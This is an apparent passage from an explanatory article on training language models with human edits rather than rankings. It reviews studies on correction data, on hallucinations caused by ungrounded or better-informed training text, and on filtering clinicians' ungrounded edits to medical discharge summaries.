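Using more writers won't help if writers as a group want something different from users. All 18 writers had trained in creative writing, and so had the people who judged their edits. The studies therefore show that writers prefer writers' edits, but not that readers in general do. The reward model trained on the edits agreed with the public's votes on chatbot responses only 51% of the time, so learning what writers liked didn't help it predict what the public liked. The votes may be noisy, since none of the models tested reached 60%. But someone who has just failed a driving test may be glad to read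 "hang in there", a cliché that any of the 18 writers would probably have cut.

Ranking also imposes a taste, usually the majority's. The 18% of Community Alignment raters who like paragraphs are outvoted each time, and the voters in Chatbot Arena who want to hear that they are right have more influence than those who don't. With edits, a company can at least see what its editors are changing and tell them to stop.

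It can also ask readers to compare the two versions blind. For edits to tone, these readers should resemble the user more than the editor. For the driving-test response, that means people who have failed a test or an exam. They would soon notice if an editor cut every expression of sympathy, but they would still miss habits that the editor had left in from the draft.

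## What changes in factual accuracy

A rater needs knowledge or a source to spot a false claim, whereas they can spot misplaced congratulations by reading the response. How correcting the claim affects the model's accuracy depends on whether the model could have got the fact right itself.

Suppose Response A had also told the learner driver, wrongly, that a third fail means retaking the theory test. An editor who deletes that sentence creates a preference pair that shows exactly which claim was false, and the model may well have read the real rule during pretraining. Suppose the editor then adds, "Your test centre is booked up until March." That may be true where the editor lives, but the user hasn't mentioned a town. This is an ungrounded edit, one that adds information the model could not have found in its input. A model trained on it may learn to state waiting times it has no way of knowing.

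### Correcting false claims

Some of the best evidence on corrections comes from models that describe images, because anyone can check a claim by looking at the picture. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct about 1,400 responses from the model Muffin. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, and most of the others were about positions, numbers or attributes.

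The researchers trained Muffin on the pairs with a version of DPO that gave corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones. People then marked the false claims in its responses to 146 prompts:

| Training | Responses with any false claim | Responses with a false claim about objects |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Short human answers about images | 65.1% | 34.3% |
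| Short answers and corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| The same, plus descriptions by GPT-4V | 75.3% | 45.2% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction is the fall in false claims about objects from 33.6% to 21.9%. That improvement came entirely from the corrections. For false claims of all kinds, half the improvement came from an existing dataset of human-written short answers to questions about images. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference. With plain DPO, 57.5% of responses were faulty, which is about three more out of 146.

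To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections worked about as well as training on the 2,200 rankings. One likely reason is that a ranking doesn't show where the mistakes are. But the rankings also covered different responses, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

The same team later found that corrections are less effective when they fix another model's mistakes. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the 2023 corrections to train LLaVA 1.5, which makes different errors from those the raters had corrected. This training reduced the share of LLaVA's detailed descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture from 54.5% to 28.5%. Training LLaVA instead on several of its own responses to the same prompts, ranked by a larger model, reduced the share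 to 10.1%.

The larger model checked each response one claim at a time, answering questions such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and ranked the response with fewer false claims higher. In a separate test, people agreed with 97% of the rankings it produced this way, and a model trained on them mentioned absent objects in 20.6% of its descriptions. When the larger model gave each response a single overall score, people agreed with 67% of its rankings, and the trained model mentioned absent objects in 53.1% of its descriptions, hardly better than with no training. Ranking can therefore improve accuracy a great deal, but only if the judge checks individual claims. It still can't fix a mistake that appears in every response, and adding the human corrections to the ranked pairs improved the model further.

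DPO can also work poorly on corrected text that the model would almost never have written. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this happens because DPO penalises large departures from the starting model. They ran SFT on the corrected responses before DPO, the order that also worked best for Berger and colleagues' translations. Trained this way on 4,800 examples, LLaVA made fewer false claims than with the previous best method, which used 16,000. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, made the corrections, so the experiment tests the training method rather than human raters.

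### Teaching a model to make things up

The last row of the table above shows that training on better text can make a model less accurate. GPT-4V wrote richer descriptions than Muffin could, so Yu and colleagues trained their model on 1,200 of them. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with false claims rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. GPT-4V worked from images at 7.6 times the resolution, so the smaller model learned to describe fine detail that its own images didn't show.

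Text about people's lives has the same problem. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had Llama 2 7B write short biographies, sometimes from memory and sometimes with relevant documents to consult. With documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, against 39.1% from memory. The researchers then trained the model on both kinds of biography and tested it from memory on 183 other people:

| Training | Claims that were correct | False claims per biography |
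|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate biographies from memory preferred to less accurate ones | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to those from memory | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Models came out less accurate when trained on the more accurate biographies, and DPO lowered accuracy far more than SFT did. An editor who looks facts up creates the same kind of pair, in which a researched response is preferred to one written from memory. Ranking the model's own biographies by accuracy was the only method that helped, and it favoured facts the model had already learned. The biographies were complete texts written by a model, though, and an edit that changes one fact might do less harm.

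*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a similar result for short factual questions. Models learned new facts from fine-tuning much more slowly than they learned examples that matched their existing knowledge. As they learned the new facts, their false answers to other questions increased proportionally. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research that suggests why. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the training responses to other questions it couldn't answer. If those responses stated specifics confidently, the model will invent specifics of its own.

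Lin and colleagues suggest using human-written answers only for prompts that don't depend on facts, such as requests for a story. For prompts that do, they used the model's own responses. They also added pairs of the model's responses ranked for accuracy. In a larger model, the full method raised the accuracy of biographies by 5.6 percentage points over standard training, with no loss of general helpfulness.

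### What clinicians add to a draft

People who edit a draft for their own use often know things that the model doesn't. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts notes for clinicians to edit. The study examined 30,000 consultations in more than 50 specialties and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

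They got that figure by having a language model look for ungrounded edits, and it flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 and agreed with the model on 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half, or higher if the model missed many ungrounded edits. Either way, such edits are common. They are often correct, since a clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

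The researchers could not publish these notes, so they simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries using MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small models read each patient's earlier notes and drafted a summary. GPT-5.5 then edited the draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for that patient. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated changes and found all of them reasonable. But drafts by one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, grew from an average of 107 words to 305, so many of these edits are closer to rewrites.

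### Sorting and reversing edits

Jeong and colleagues split each edited summary into its smallest changes, each made for a single reason, and classify every change in three ways:

- Clinical or non-clinical: whether it alters medical content or only wording and layout.
- Grounded or ungrounded: for clinical changes, whether the notes given to the model support it.
- Global or personal: whether most clinicians would make it or it reflects one person's preference.

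Suppose the notes record that a patient with pneumonia received ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, and has had no fever since day three. The model drafts:

> Admitted with pneumonia and treated with antibiotics. No fever since day three.

The clinician changes this to:

> Admitted w/ pneumonia and treated with ceftriaxone. No fever since day three. Repeat chest X-ray clear.

Naming the drug is a clinical change that the notes support, and most clinicians would probably make it. Shortening "with" to "w/" is a non-clinical change and a matter of personal style. Adding the X-ray result is a clinical change that the notes don't support, because a radiologist gave the clinician the result by phone and it was never written in the notes. A model trained on the edited version might learn to report clear X-rays when no X-ray was taken.

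The filter deletes the X-ray sentence and keeps the other two changes. A stricter version also restores "with". In general, the filter removes ungrounded additions and restores text that ungrounded edits deleted or replaced. GPT-5.5 sorts the edits, reverses the ungrounded ones, and then repairs any broken sentences. An earlier study, *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), tested this idea by hand, removing unsupported statements from 100 training examples.

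The filter can restore a false statement. Suppose the notes list a patient as a smoker, but she tells the clinician that she quit last year. If the clinician changes "smoker" to "ex-smoker", the filter reverses the edit because the notes don't support it. That is reasonable in a training example, since a model that has only the notes should report what they contain. The patient's record, however, must keep the clinician's version.

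GPT-5.5 sorted the changes fairly well but made many errors. Its decisions about whether a change was grounded matched clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. It did about as well at separating clinical from non-clinical changes, matching the nurse practitioners on 18 of 24. When separating global from personal changes, it matched them on only 13 of 25, which is about chance. This is partly because people don't share a clear idea of what counts as a personal preference. The three practitioners who reviewed each change all agreed on only 16 of those 25.

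### What filtering recovered

Jeong and colleagues used SFT to train each small model on the raw edits and on the filtered ones. The table gives the results for Qwen. MEDCON measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's, and the accuracy score measures how faithful the whole summary is to the notes.

| Training | MEDCON (0 to 1) | Accuracy score (1 to 5) | Claims supported by the notes | Average length |
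|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90% | 109 words |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75% | 280 words |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88% | 220 words |

Training on raw edits made Qwen's summaries much more like a clinician's but much less faithful to the notes. It also lowered the accuracy scores of the other two models, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma. For Qwen, filtering kept over 90% of the gain in MEDCON and nearly all the original accuracy, even though the summaries were still twice as long as before training.

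When the researchers reversed a random three-quarters of the ungrounded edits, Qwen's accuracy score recovered only to 2.72, a little over half of what it had lost to the raw edits. MEDCON barely changed however many they reversed, so the ungrounded edits contributed almost nothing to its improvement. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter gave an accuracy score of 2.85, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how well the filter finds ungrounded edits.

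Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries with those of the untrained models for 10 hospital admissions. They judged the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits in 8 of the 10. The model trained on filtered edits was better than the untrained one in 3, equal in 6 and worse in 1. With the stricter filter, which also reversed personal edits, the trained model was better in 5, equal in 1 and worse in 4. Ten admissions are too few to choose between the two filters, but the problem with raw edits is clear enough, especially as the automatic scores also show it.

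When the researchers trained the models on summaries the clinicians had written entirely by hand, all three also became less faithful to the notes on every measure. People have even more room to add outside knowledge when they rewrite a text than when they edit it.

The study has important limits. The training edits were simulated, the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and discharge summaries are just one kind of document. MIMIC-III may also lack some of the notes that clinicians had at the time, which would make some edits look ungrounded when they weren't. The researchers used only SFT, so the study doesn't show whether DPO on the same edits would do better or, as with the biographies, worse. A larger model might have more medical knowledge, but it still wouldn't have the result of an X-ray that isn't in the notes.

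### Safeguards for paid raters

A company that pays its editors can prevent many ungrounded edits instead of filtering them out later. Clinicians can't forget what they learned at the bedside, but apart from what paid raters already know or look up, their information comes from the company. The company should therefore show raters the same documents, search results and conversation that the model had. It should also show images at the same resolution, or raters will correct details that weren't visible in the model's input.

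Editors should also give a source for every fact they add or change. If the source is a passage in the model's input, the edit is grounded and a second person can check it quickly. If the source is a web page, the developer can add the page to the model's input before training on the edit. The model then learns to take facts from a source rather than state them without one.

This is harder for an ordinary chatbot question, where the model has only the prompt and what it learned in pretraining. An editor can't tell what the model learned, but the developer can ask it the same question several times and see whether it ever gives the right answer. If it never does, deleting the false claim is safer than replacing it. Editors can also turn many ungrounded claims into advice that holds for everyone. For example, "Your test centre is booked up until March" could become "Check the waiting times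 now, because some test centres fill up months ahead."

Editors should record a reason for each change. Jeong and colleagues had to use a language model to guess the clinicians' reasons afterwards, and its guesses about personal preference were nearly worthless. A short label such as "contradicts the notes", "missing from the draft" or "I prefer this wording" takes seconds to choose. Editors won't always recognise their own preferences, so for the last category it would help to ask a second editor whether they would have made the same change.

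Blind comparison works for tone but won't catch ungrounded edits. A second rater who sees only the two versions will probably prefer the one with the X-ray result, because it is more informative and may well be true. Checkers need to see the model's input and answer a separate question about whether it supports each new claim. Developers should test the trained model the same way, since a score based only on similarity to human-written summaries would have ranked the model trained on raw edits first.

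Reversed edits are still worth keeping, because they show what information the model lacks. If clinicians keep adding X-ray results to their summaries, the remedy is to give the model access to the X-ray reports.
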